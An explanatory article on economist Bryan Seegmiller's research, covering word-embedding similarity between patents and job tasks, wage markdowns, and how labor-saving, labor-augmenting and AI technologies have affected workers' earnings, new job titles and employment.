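# Bryan Seegmiller: career and research on technology, AI and jobs

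## Career, co-authors and the method of matching technologies to job tasks

Bryan Seegmiller is an economist and an assistant professor of finance at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. He studies how new technology changes jobs, pay and company profits. He writes nearly all his papers with co-authors, and most of the papers rely on the same method. The researchers compare text describing a technology, usually a patent, with text describing what people do at work, and treat a close match as a sign that the technology is relevant to that work.

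The technique matters to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and employment because it works on old documents as well as new ones. Chatbots have been widely used for only a few years, but American patents go back far enough to cover knitting machines, plate glass and the computer. "The only thing we have the ability to learn from is the past," Seegmiller said in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), an article about a study of patents from 1850 to 2024. Brookings (2025), a Washington research institute, devoted an episode of its economics podcast to the same study. RePEc's *Bryan Seegmiller*, his page in an open index of economics research, lists works that cite him, including a Statistics Canada report on employment since generative AI and "GPTs are GPTs", an early and influential estimate of how much work large language models could affect.

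### Career and co-authors

Seegmiller earned a B.S. in economics and mathematics at Brigham Young University, according to his profile at Equitable Growth, a research funder in Washington. He completed a Ph.D. in financial economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2022 with the thesis *Essays in Labor and Finance*. Its three chapters deal with employers' power over wages, with patents and occupations, and with how stock prices move when banks and other financial institutions become less willing to bear risk. He joined Kellogg in July 2022.

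Seegmiller teaches at the Kellogg School of Management. His Finance I course covers how to value a project, a company or a security. He also teaches AI Foundations for Managers – Finance, which covers how financial firms use machine learning for forecasting, automated trading, credit risk and fraud detection, and how markets value firms that develop or adopt AI. The AI course requires no programming experience.

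His first co-authors were his teachers. He names four advisers in the acknowledgements of his paper on wages: Leonid Kogan and Lawrence Schmidt of MIT's Sloan School of Management, Dimitris Papanikolaou of Kellogg, and the MIT labor economist David Autor. Kogan supervised the thesis. The patent project belongs to Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, and its first version dates from December 2019, more than two years before Seegmiller finished his doctorate. It went through two other titles before it became Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019), *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*. ("Vintage-specific human capital" means skills tied to one generation of technology.)

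Seegmiller studies new kinds of jobs with Autor, Caroline Chin and Anna Salomons. Their main paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, and a sequel appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in August 2026. In 2020, while Seegmiller was still a student, Equitable Growth gave him $76,000 for a project titled "Where does new work come from?"

Seegmiller also wrote two 2025 papers with Papanikolaou and Schmidt. Menaka Hampole, a Kellogg graduate now at Yale, was a co-author of the study of how companies used AI between 2014 and 2023. Huben Liu, a Kellogg doctoral student, was a co-author of the study of two centuries of innovation.

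### Tasks, exposure and breakthrough patents

Economists who study automation usually divide an occupation into tasks. A loan clerk, for example, interviews applicants, checks credit records and prepares documents, and a machine may take over one of these tasks but not the others. Technology exposure measures how closely a job's tasks match the text that describes a technology.

The usual way to arrive at such a measure is to compare descriptions of job tasks with assumptions about which tasks AI might feasibly complete, as Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, explained in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). Seegmiller and his co-authors use documents instead of these assumptions. Most of their work uses patents, but the AI study used LinkedIn profiles in which employees described what their firms used AI for, according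 to Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn't Have to Drown Workers* (2025). The economist Michael Webb had also matched patents to occupations, but only for robots, software and AI. Kogan and colleagues wanted a series that ran from 1850 to 2010 and covered every kind of technology.

Most patents change little, so the team counts only breakthrough patents. Papanikolaou, Bryan Kelly, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy had already developed a way to find these. Their method compares the wording of each patent with that of earlier and later patents. A breakthrough must be both new, meaning it differs from earlier patents, and influential, meaning later patents resemble it. Because patents are dated, the team can count the breakthroughs that closely match an occupation's tasks in each year. Glassblowers, for instance, belong to an occupation whose exposure to breakthroughs was high in the early 1900s,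 when inventors patented a mechanical method of making glass sheets.

If employment then falls in a highly exposed occupation, the cause may be something other than the technology, such as an earlier drop in demand for what those workers made. Economists therefore look for an instrument, a source of variation in exposure that they believe is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues base theirs on historical hiring networks, meaning the universities where each firm used to recruit. Old recruiting ties can make it easier for a firm to adopt AI, and there is no obvious reason why they would predict a fall in demand for one of its occupations. The causal claim depends on the assumption that they don't.

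### From words to a similarity score

Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt describe the matching method in *Measuring Document Similarity with Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings* (2023), published in *Explorations in Economic History*. They also put the data and code online.

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. This works well for comparing patents with each other, because patent lawyers write alike, but poorly for comparing a patent with a job description. Seegmiller and colleagues give the example of one text that contains "dog" and "cat" and another that contains "puppy" and "kitten". If ones and zeros mark which of the four words each text contains, the texts become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their similarity score is zero because they share no words, although they mean nearly the same thing.

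The remedy is to give each word a position in space, so that related words lie near each other. The authors mostly use GloVe, a free set of such word vectors from the Stanford researchers Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning. To build it, a computer goes through a vast body of text and counts how often word *k* turns up within ten words of word *i*, with less credit the further away it stands. Call that count X(i,k). The computer then searches for vectors x(i) and x(k), and a constant b for each word, such that

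x(i) · x(k) + b(i) + b(k) ≈ log X(i,k)

for as many pairs as possible, by a weighted version of ordinary least squares. Words that keep the same company end up with similar vectors. Each vector has 300 numbers, which mean nothing one by one; only the positions of words relative to each other carry information. The version in the paper comes from 840 billion words and word fragments of web text. Seegmiller and his co-authors could have trained vectors on their own documents, but about 700 occupation descriptions are far too few for that, and they wanted what they call a "neutral third party" between the language of patents and the language of work.

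They then reduce each document to its nouns and verbs and combine the vectors of those words, giving rare words more weight. A word's weight is its share of the words in the document multiplied by the logarithm of (number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain the word). They calculate the logarithm separately for patents and for occupations, so "invention" gets almost no weight in a patent because nearly all patents contain it.

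The last step is to measure the angle between the two combined vectors. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A made-up two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a patent is reduced to two words, "loan" and "system", and that one patent in a thousand contains "loan" while one in ten contains "system". With base-10 logarithms, the rarity terms are 3 and 1. Each word makes up half the text, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Within each task below, the two words have equal weight.

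| Text | Word vectors | Combined vector | Similarity to the patent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent: loan system | loan (3, 1), system (1, 1) | (5, 2) | – |
| Task: assess credit | assess (2, 1), credit (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.998 |
| Task: lift crates | lift (0, 3), crate (2, 5) | (1, 4) | 0.585 |

For the credit task, the score is (5 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (√29 × √10), or 17 ÷ 17.03. The patent shares no words with either task, so a count of shared words would have scored both at zero. Giving "loan" more weight than "system" also separates the two tasks more clearly. With equal weights, the patent's vector would have pointed along (2, 1), and the scores would have been 0.990 and 0.651.

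Lifting crates scores 0.585 even though it is unrelated to loans. Real scores are also almost all positive, and most of the information is in their order. The researchers therefore often set every score below a high cut-off to zero. In one exercise, they drop the bottom 80% and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1.

The top matches look sensible. For an 1883 patent on a knitting machine, the closest occupation is setting up and running textile knitting and weaving machines. For a 1999 patent on a system that allocates funds among financial accounts, the top matches are financial managers, credit analysts and loan interviewers. For railroad conductors, the closest patent is an automatic train control system. Comparing about ten million patents with 700 occupations took minutes on 16 processor cores in 2022. The team estimated that BERT, a language model that reads each word in context, would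 have needed several months. For its later study of two centuries, the team used a language model to write task descriptions for occupations in old censuses.

Plausible examples are weak evidence that the similarity scores are accurate, and Seegmiller and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no objective measure of how similar two texts are. Their closest test is whether workers move more often between occupations with similar descriptions, as they should if the scores capture what people do at work. The data show that they do. Across some 258,000 pairs of occupations, similarity accounts for 21% of the variation in where job-changers go, after adjusting for the fact that some occupations lose or attract more people than others. Similarity based on a weighted word count accounts for 15%, and similarity based on a model that sorts words into topics accounts for about 2%.

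This is a fair test of the vectors, but it compares job descriptions with each other, while the research on technology depends on comparing patents with jobs. Support for those comparisons comes from the authors' inspection of hundreds of matches and from the scores' ability to predict later changes in employment and wages.

### What a match leaves open

A high score is not evidence that any employer has adopted the technology. A patent's text would match the same tasks even if the invention were never used or cost more than the labor it would save. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that, in current data, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure to AI but low on actual use of it, and that different exposure measures give conflicting results.

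The score also doesn't distinguish technologies that replace workers from those that help them. Patents for software that drafts contracts and software that lets a lawyer search them faster would both lie close to a lawyer's tasks. Kogan and colleagues say they began with no view on which kind their measure captured. They concluded that it mostly picks up labor-saving inventions only after they saw employment and pay fall in occupations with high exposure. Because they inferred this from outcomes across many occupations, it may not hold for a particular patent or for the next technology.

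They also acknowledge that their method misses work that a technology creates, because it starts from tasks that people already do. The papers with Autor, Chin and Salomons address this gap.

### Employers' power over pay

Seegmiller's solo paper, *Valuing Labor Market Power* (2025), estimates how much of the profit of American public companies comes from paying workers less than the value of what they produce. It puts the amount at 20–25% of aggregate capital income (the part of company income that goes to owners), or about 4% of revenues. The paper, which Kellogg lists as a working paper, doesn't use patents or text matching.

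The theory is old and short. In a perfectly competitive labor market, a firm that paid a little below the going rate would lose all its workers. Real workers have reasons to stay, so the firm faces a trade-off: a lower wage saves money on everyone who remains but costs it some staff. How sharp the trade-off is depends on the labor supply elasticity, ε, the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for the firm when it changes the wage by 1%. A firm that sets the wage w to maximise profit will choose

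w = ε ÷ (1 + ε) × the value of what one more worker adds

The worker receives four-fifths of that value when the elasticity is 4, but only half when it is 1. Economists call the shortfall a wage markdown.

To estimate the elasticity ε, Seegmiller needed events that make a firm want more workers without changing how much people like working there. He used the firm's stock return as an instrument, after removing what it shares with the rest of its industry. A jump in the share price reflects unexpected good news about future business, which leads firms to hire. In the December 2023 draft, a revision of Seegmiller (2021), *Valuing Labor Market Power*, he linked Census Bureau earnings records to the accounts of listed companies for 1991 to 2014. He found that a return ten percentage points higher went with about 1.2% more employment growth and 0.46% more wage growth, and the ratio of the two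 gives an elasticity of about 2.5.

The elasticity varied widely around the average, from 4.3 among the quarter of firms with the lowest output per worker to 1.2 among the most productive quarter. The formula alone would overstate the markdowns, because a firm that underpays its staff has to keep finding and training replacements. With that cost in the model, Seegmiller estimated in the 2023 draft that the least productive firms paid 94% of the value of a worker's marginal output and the most productive 62%. Productive firms can pay more than their rivals and still pay well below the value their workers add. He suspects that this power over wages comes partly from skills specific to one employer, which leave workers with fewer places to go.

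The size of the effect is less settled than the pattern. Both the thesis and the 2023 draft put markdowns at two-fifths of capital income, nearly twice the current figure. Seegmiller tested the instrument in several ways, such as replacing a firm's own stock returns with those of its customers, and got nearly the same elasticities. *Employment Relationships, Wage Setting, and Labor Market Power* (Agostinelli, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025) argues that workers may stay in a job because it builds skills that will benefit them later. On this account, a firm can face a low elasticity without underpaying anyone, and markdown estimates taken directly from elasticities tend to be too high. Seegmiller's correction for the cost of replacing workers also lowers the estimated markdowns, but it accounts for firms' reasons for keeping workers rather than workers' reasons for staying.

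## What patents show about workers' pay and new kinds of jobs

Workers' skills can be specific to a technology (vintage-specific human capital) as well as to an employer. Technology-specific skills may lose much of their value when the next generation of tools arrives, even if the new tools make the job more productive. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, last revised November 2025), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found signs of this loss in the earnings records of American workers.

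### Sorting tasks with GPT-4

The team wanted to separate technology that does people's work from technology that helps them do it. They started from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US Labor Department catalog that describes jobs in about 90,000 sentences. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, one sentence at a time and defined a routine task as one that follows explicit rules, repeats the same procedure and could in principle be programmed into a machine. GPT-4 labeled 62% of the sentences routine, 15% non-routine and 22% a mixture. The team counted the mixed sentences as non-routine. The share of routine tasks in each occupation correlates at 0.81 with an older index of routine work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

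Kogan and colleagues intend "routine" to describe a lasting property of a task. Booking an airline ticket, for example, was routine work long before computers could do it. But GPT-4 learned from recent text, and they concede that its answers may reflect the current state of technology. It might label a task routine partly because its training text describes machines doing it, which would introduce some hindsight into the measure. They got similar results when they had GPT-4 sort the tasks again by how much experience each one requires, but this check is limited because it relies on the same model.

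Each occupation now has a routine text and a non-routine text, and the team scores how close every breakthrough patent is to each. They assume that a patent close to the routine tasks saves labor and that a patent close to the non-routine tasks augments it. One invention can do both. The patent for amplifying DNA sequences is closest to the non-routine tasks of biochemists and to the routine tasks of medical laboratory technicians, so it counts as labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for technicians.

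A worker's labor-saving exposure in a given year is

exposure = routine share of the occupation's tasks × log(1 + sum of similarity scores)

where the sum covers the breakthrough patents that firms in the worker's industry received that year. Labor-augmenting exposure uses the non-routine share and the non-routine scores. Because the sum differs between industries, two clerks with the same duties can have different exposure.

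The date of a patent is only a rough guide to when workplaces began using the technology. A firm may use an invention before the patent office approves it, and other firms may take years to follow. The authors have no direct data on adoption. In their example of order clerks, the technology arrived gradually rather than in a single year. Patents related to the routine part of that job surged in the 1990s with the rise of online shopping, and the clerks' hourly wages then fell by about 20% compared with those of other clerical workers.

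### What happened to people already in the job

Social Security records track a person's yearly earnings, and the Current Population Survey, a government household survey, records people's occupations. The authors linked the two, using earnings from 1978 to 2016, and got about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55. This link let them record a person's occupation before a technology appeared and then follow that person's earnings through changes of employer, industry or occupation.

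They compared workers' average earnings over the next five years with their average over the previous three. They also compared workers of similar age and earnings history who were in different occupations within the same industry, or in different industries within the same occupation. The estimates below show the effect of moving from the median level of exposure to the 90th percentile. Relative pay means a worker's pay compared with that of others in the same occupation and industry.

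| Workers already in the job | Labor-saving exposure | Labor-augmenting exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −2.1% | −1.3% |
| Aged 25–35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| Highest-paid 5% | −2.6% | −4.6% |

The paper's text gives an average earnings loss from labor-saving technology of 2.2–2.9%, but its table of estimates shows 1.7–2.3%, depending on the controls, and its model uses the table's 2.1%. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough in the Great Recession.

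Labor-saving technology hurts nearly all workers exposed to it by similar amounts, whether they work in offices or factories and whether or not they are graduates. The exception is workers whose jobs depend mainly on dealing with people, who lose almost nothing from either kind of technology. The authors see no clear pattern by age. That may be slightly too strong, since the oldest group loses a statistically significant 1.1 points more than the youngest in their instrumental-variable estimates.

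Losses from labor-augmenting technology vary much more across workers. The youngest workers lose no pay on average, while the best-paid 5% lose more than they do from labor-saving technology. This would be expected if high pay within a job partly reflects skill with the old tools. High pay could also come from a generous employer or a union contract, so the authors ranked workers in several other ways, including by pay after removing differences between firms and between union and non-union workers. The loss for the top 5% stayed between 3.6% and 5.0%.

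A minority of workers lose far more than these averages. The records give no reason for a job change, so a job counts as lost when a worker leaves an employer within five years and has earnings growth in the bottom fifth. That happens to about 18% of workers, and high labor-saving exposure raises the share by 1.1 percentage points. These workers' earnings fall by about 60%, or 94 log points, so the extra job losses account for roughly one point of the average 2.1% loss, or about half. For the best-paid 5%, high labor-augmenting exposure adds 3.8 percentage points to the chance of job loss, enough to account for about three-quarters of their decline. Both shares are rough, because a sharp fall in earnings is part of the definition of job loss.

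### How a group can gain while its members lose

Seegmiller and his coauthors also used census data to track whole groups of workers, defined by occupation and industry, over ten years. Total pay fell by 4.6% in groups with high exposure to labor-saving technology. It rose by 9.1% in groups with high exposure to labor-augmenting technology, even though pay fell for the people already in those jobs. Nearly all of that rise came from an 8.3% increase in employment, and average pay hardly changed.

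A made-up example shows how the results fit together. Suppose 100 people in a job each earn $50,000, for a total of $5 million. After new software arrives, ten of them leave, the 90 who stay earn $49,000 each, and 20 newcomers who know the software earn $54,500 each. The job now has 110 workers and total pay of $5.5 million. Employment and total pay are both up 10%, and average pay is still $50,000, but everyone who stayed earns 2% less. The ten who left are no longer counted in the job's figures, though Social Security records would still include any earnings they have.

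Newcomers to an occupation do seem to gain from labor-augmenting technology. The researchers matched people entering an occupation and industry with similar people already there, and compared the newcomers' later earnings with the incumbents' earlier earnings. High labor-augmenting exposure was associated with a gain of 2.4–4.1% for newcomers, while labor-saving exposure made no clear difference. The sample is small, with about 57,500 observations, and the survey doesn't show exactly when someone changed occupation. People also choose which jobs to enter, and matching on age, sex, education and past income may not capture what makes them suited to the new technology. The researchers therefore put more weight on the differences among incumbents.

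Their model explains why the two kinds of technology push a group's total pay in opposite directions. When the machine for a task becomes cheaper, firms use it in place of people, and the elasticity ν measures how easily they can make the switch. The task itself also becomes cheaper, so firms want more of it, and the elasticity ψ measures how much more. Pay for the task rises or falls with the sign of

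ψ − ν

The authors estimate ψ at 1.21. For routine tasks, ν is 1.70, so ψ − ν is −0.49 and pay falls. For non-routine tasks, ν is 0.86, so ψ − ν is +0.35 and pay rises. To account for incumbents' losses, the authors assume that workers lose some skill with each new generation of technology, and that those who were best at using the old one lose more. The model then matches the average loss almost exactly, but it predicts a loss of only 3.0% for the best-paid 5%, against 4.6% in the data. Since the authors chose the parameters to fit these results, a good match shows only that the explanation is consistent.

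These losses are relative to other workers, so they leave out any benefit that a whole industry shares. Among industries within the same broad sector, a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's overall exposure went with 2.5% higher earnings for its workers over five years, apart from the direct effects. Some workers whose own tasks are exposed may therefore gain overall. But industries differ in many ways besides their patents, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between similar workers.

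### Using older breakthroughs as an instrument

Firms may invent machines to replace workers in jobs where labor is scarce and expensive, and those workers' pay might have fallen back even without the machines. Kogan and colleagues found little sign that past wage growth predicts later exposure. They also built a shift-share instrument.

The "shift" is a prediction of how many breakthroughs each class of technology will produce. It relies only on breakthroughs in *other* classes 5 to 20 years earlier, and gives more weight to classes whose patents use similar language. The "share" measures how strongly breakthroughs in a class were connected to a given industry and occupation 5 to 10 years earlier. For labor-saving technology, the instrument is

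routine share × sum over classes of (past connection × predicted breakthroughs)

Suppose advances in electronics lead to a burst of patents for payment machines a decade later. Parking attendants' exposure then rises for a reason unrelated to what they were earning. The argument fails if the earlier advances affected attendants' pay other than through the patents, for example by changing demand for parking in a way that hurt attendants more than their colleagues.

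With the instrument, the average loss from labor-saving technology is 2.3%, close to the original 2.1%. The average loss from labor-augmenting technology is 1.2%, but its margin of error includes zero. For the best-paid 5%, the loss is again 4.6% and clearly different from zero. So the evidence for cause and effect is good for labor-saving technology and for the best-paid workers, but weaker for the average worker whose job gets better tools.

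### What the single measure had hidden

*Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used one exposure score for all of an occupation's tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with 1.3% lower earnings on average and 2.5% lower earnings for the highest-paid workers. These figures aren't comparable with the later ones, which use a different step in exposure. The authors also searched patent texts for the language that best predicted falling employment. A score based on that language had a correlation of about 75% with their original score, which supported their view that the original score mostly captured labor-saving inventions.

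The large losses at the top were puzzling because economists usually expect technology to favor skilled workers. The authors argued that skilled workers can gain as a group even as the skills of some become obsolete. With a single score, however, they couldn't distinguish workers whose tasks a machine had taken over from those who lacked the skills for a new tool. In a later version, Kogan and colleagues suspected that the score mixed the two, and splitting it supported that view. The extra losses of the best-paid workers come almost entirely from labor-augmenting technology. The split also showed that employment grows with such technology, which wasn't visible with the single score because overall employment declined.

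### New job titles since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) identifies new kinds of work using a reference book that the US Census Bureau keeps for its own staff.

People who fill in the census describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks classify the answers with an index of roughly 35,000 occupation titles. When clerks repeatedly find a title that matches no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Seegmiller and his coauthors compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, using software and a lot of checking by hand, and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. For instance, they excluded "Software applications developer" because the index already included "Software developer".

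New titles in the Census Bureau's index include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and drama therapist (2018). The index lags behind the jobs people do. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before airplane designer got an entry. The bureau also rarely deletes old titles, so the index can't show which jobs have disappeared.

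Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the 1940 index. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count the workers under each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the researchers assume that 40% of its workers do new work. When they checked this assumption against individual records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than one for one with the number of new titles.

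Until 1980, new job titles were spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work, and many were in middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, new work shifted toward well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. College graduates found new professional jobs instead of middle-paid ones, while workers without degrees found new jobs mostly in personal and health services.

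To find out where new job titles come from, the authors matched patents from 1920 to 2018 to occupations in two ways. Automation exposure measures how closely a patent matches the tasks workers perform. Augmentation exposure measures how closely it matches the job titles in the census index, which they treat as descriptions of what an occupation produces. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matches the tasks of mail handlers, so it counts as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for the occupation that includes fingernail technicians.

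Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles, while automation patents did not predict new titles. The augmentation score and the count of new work both come from job titles, so shared wording could explain some of that link. This is less of a concern for the other main result, that employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Both results held when Seegmiller and his coauthors used breakthroughs from two decades earlier as an instrument. The harm from automation seems to have grown since 1980 without a matching increase in the benefits of augmentation, but they warn that their scores are too imprecise to settle this.

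Patents also miss much innovation, including inventions that firms keep secret, and some new work has little to do with technology. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new job titles in the occupations it affected. Changes in the population's age structure raised demand for some services, which led to new titles. This helps explain the new jobs in personal care, where there were few augmenting patents.

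### Two meanings of augmentation

Readers who put the two studies side by side can easily go wrong, because the authors use similar words for different measurements.

| | Kogan and colleagues | Autor and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor-saving, or automation | Patent resembles routine tasks | Patent resembles tasks of any kind |
| Labor-augmenting, or augmentation | Patent resembles non-routine tasks | Patent resembles job or industry titles |
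| Patents included | Breakthroughs only | All patents, weighted by citations |
| Who or what they follow | Individual workers and groups | Occupations and industries |

One patented system for estimating construction costs closely matches the non-routine tasks of architects, so Kogan and colleagues count it as labor-augmenting. Under the method of Autor and colleagues, the same match would count toward automation, and the patent would count as augmentation only if it also resembled the titles of architects' jobs. Reassuringly, both teams find employment growth where their own measure of augmentation is high. But *New Frontiers* doesn't follow individuals, so its growing occupations may also include long-serving workers whose pay is falling.

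### Who does new work, and what it pays

A growing occupation may simply need more people to do the same work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares that kind of growth with new work, using individual census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey records from 2011 to 2023. Autor and colleagues found that younger and more educated people do a disproportionate share of new work, even within narrowly defined occupations and industries.

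New work also pays more. The authors attribute this to its need for expertise that few people have yet, according to *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center. In the summary, 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, far below the 60% in *New Frontiers*, which counts from 1940. For both to be right, about two-fifths of today's workers would have to be in job titles that first appeared between 1940 and 1970. That seems high, and the earlier paper's assumption that workers are spread evenly across job titles may explain part of the gap.

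Autor and colleagues trace new work to surges in demand in particular places and periods. They argue that it offsets automation by adding jobs and making human expertise more valuable. The age pattern resembles the one in the Social Security records, where labor-augmenting technology brought higher pay for newcomers and no average loss for existing workers under 35. A 50-year-old who was good at the old version of the job is less likely to benefit in either case.

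## Employment when technology takes over some or all of a job's tasks

Hampole and colleagues built a model of how technology affects employment, based on how exposed a job's tasks are on average and how unevenly that exposure is spread across them. The model distinguishes technology that takes over a small part of a job, such as software that files a professor's expense reports, from technology that takes over nearly all of it, as the automatic telephone exchange did for operators. Both kinds save labor but would be expected to affect employment differently.

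### Mean exposure and exposure concentration

In the model, either a worker or a piece of software can do each task, and technological progress makes the software cheaper. The exposure of task *j*, written ε(j), is the size of that price cut. The weight ω(j) is the task's importance to the job, and the weights of all the tasks add up to 1. Then

mean exposure = sum over tasks of ω(j) × ε(j)

exposure concentration = sum over tasks of ω(j) × (ε(j) − mean exposure)²

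Concentration is the variance of exposure across the tasks. Suppose two jobs each have four equally important tasks.

| | Exposure of each task | Mean exposure | Exposure concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Job B | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

For job B, the concentration is (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.12.

Average exposure is the same in both jobs, but in the model job B keeps more of its workers, for two reasons. First, workers move hours from tasks with above-average exposure to other tasks. Someone in job B spends less time on the first task and more on the other three, but someone in job A can't benefit from shifting hours because all the tasks are equally exposed.

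The second reason is arithmetic, and it applies even if nobody shifts effort between tasks. Suppose a worker earns $50 from each of two tasks. If technology halves the price of both, she earns $50 in total. If it instead halves the price of one task twice, she earns $12.50 from that task and $50 from the other, or $62.50 in total. In the model, more people choose a job when it pays more.

Employment in an occupation at a given firm then changes by roughly

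employment growth ≈ −a × mean exposure + b × exposure concentration + firm-wide effect + economy-wide effect

As in the model by Kogan and colleagues, cheaper technology both replaces workers and raises demand for what they produce. The number *a* is positive when the replacement effect is stronger, and *b* is never negative. The firm-wide effect comes from growth. If AI makes a company more productive or helps it launch new products, the company hires more people in every occupation, including those not exposed to AI.

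Sales managers and telemarketers have similar average exposure to software that automates customer service. Sales managers' exposure is more concentrated in a few tasks, so the model predicts that they lose fewer jobs.

### Finding companies' uses of AI

To test the model, the team searched LinkedIn profiles, collected by the data firm Revelio Labs, for people who had developed AI systems for their employers. Llama 3.1, a language model, then extracted more than a million uses of AI from the descriptions of about 500,000 positions. One JPMorgan employee had worked on models that forecast risk and fraud in lending. The closest task in O*NET, the Labor Department's current database of occupations, is the credit analyst's task of preparing reports on the risk of lending money.

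A task counts as exposed to an AI use when their text similarity is in the top 5% of all pairs. The team set ε(j) to the share of a firm's AI uses that match the task, and based the weights on O*NET's importance scores. They then multiplied the mean and the concentration by log(1 + number of AI uses), so that exposure is higher at firms that use more AI. An accountant at JPMorgan can therefore have different exposure from one at Walmart.

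Résumés don't show AI that a company buys from outside suppliers. Even so, across groups of firms, the share with AI staff has a correlation of about 0.9 with the share that report using AI in a Census Bureau survey.

The team first used 14 million job postings from 2010 to 2023 to check whether the matched AI replaces people or helps them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a task's exposure reduced mentions of related skills by about 2% over five years, compared with other tasks in the same occupation at the same firm. The team therefore treats matched AI as labor-saving. The postings are also its most direct evidence that employers move work away from exposed tasks, although they show what firms want from new hires, not how existing staff spend their time.

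Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so the authors used the instrument based on old recruiting ties. They predicted the share of a firm's staff who work on AI as

predicted AI share = sum over universities of (share of the firm's 2005–2009 staff who came from there × share of its graduates at other firms who work on AI)

State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial firms, but State Street hired mostly in New England and BNY Mellon mostly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If more graduates from New England universities go into AI, State Street can adopt it more cheaply. A firm might also use AI for jobs it struggles to fill, so the authors predicted each task's exposure from AI uses at all other firms.

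To check whether the results arose because companies that recruit from Stanford or MIT are better companies, the authors dropped the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 biggest AI employers and all high-tech industries. The estimates shrank somewhat but remained statistically significant.

### The size of each effect

The table gives the change in an occupation's employment at a firm over five years for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

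| | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Exposure concentration | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| Firm's overall use of AI | +10% to +11% | about +20% |

All three effects have the signs the model predicts. The concentration effect is the least certain, because using the instrument makes the estimate four to seven times larger. The authors attribute the increase to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few recorded AI uses to calculate a variance from. The last row holds a job's own exposure fixed, so its estimate overstates the effect on a whole company. Total employment at a firm grew by 6.8 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of AI use.

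Together, the effects nearly cancel out at most levels of pay. In the best-paid jobs, mean exposure alone would have cut the share of employment by about 7% over five years, but the net result was a gain of about 3%. The middle 60% of the pay distribution saw essentially no change. Differences between types of work were larger:

| Occupation group | Mean exposure | Concentration | Firm's AI use | Net effect |
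| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business and financial | −9.8% | +5.9% | +1.7% | −2.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6% | +2.5% | +2.8% | −1.3% |
| Management | −2.1% | +1.4% | +0.9% | +0.2% |
| Legal | +10.9% | −6.3% | +2.9% | +7.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3% | −6.4% | −11.4% | −4.6% |

These figures are relative to the average job, so low exposure appears as a gain. Food workers had little exposure to AI, but their employment still fell relative to the average because their employers rarely used AI and grew more slowly. Across detailed occupations, the AI measures account for 14–16% of the variation in employment growth.

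The small net effect comes from comparing occupations with each other in the same years, so it doesn't show how AI affected the total number of jobs. The data cover only listed companies and leave out computer and mathematical occupations, including software developers, because those workers often build or maintain the AI.

Most of the period also predates generative AI. The employment data end in 2023 and the outcomes are five-year changes, so these estimates reflect AI uses from 2018 or earlier. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, though on different tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records through June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations.

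### Patents and census records since 1850

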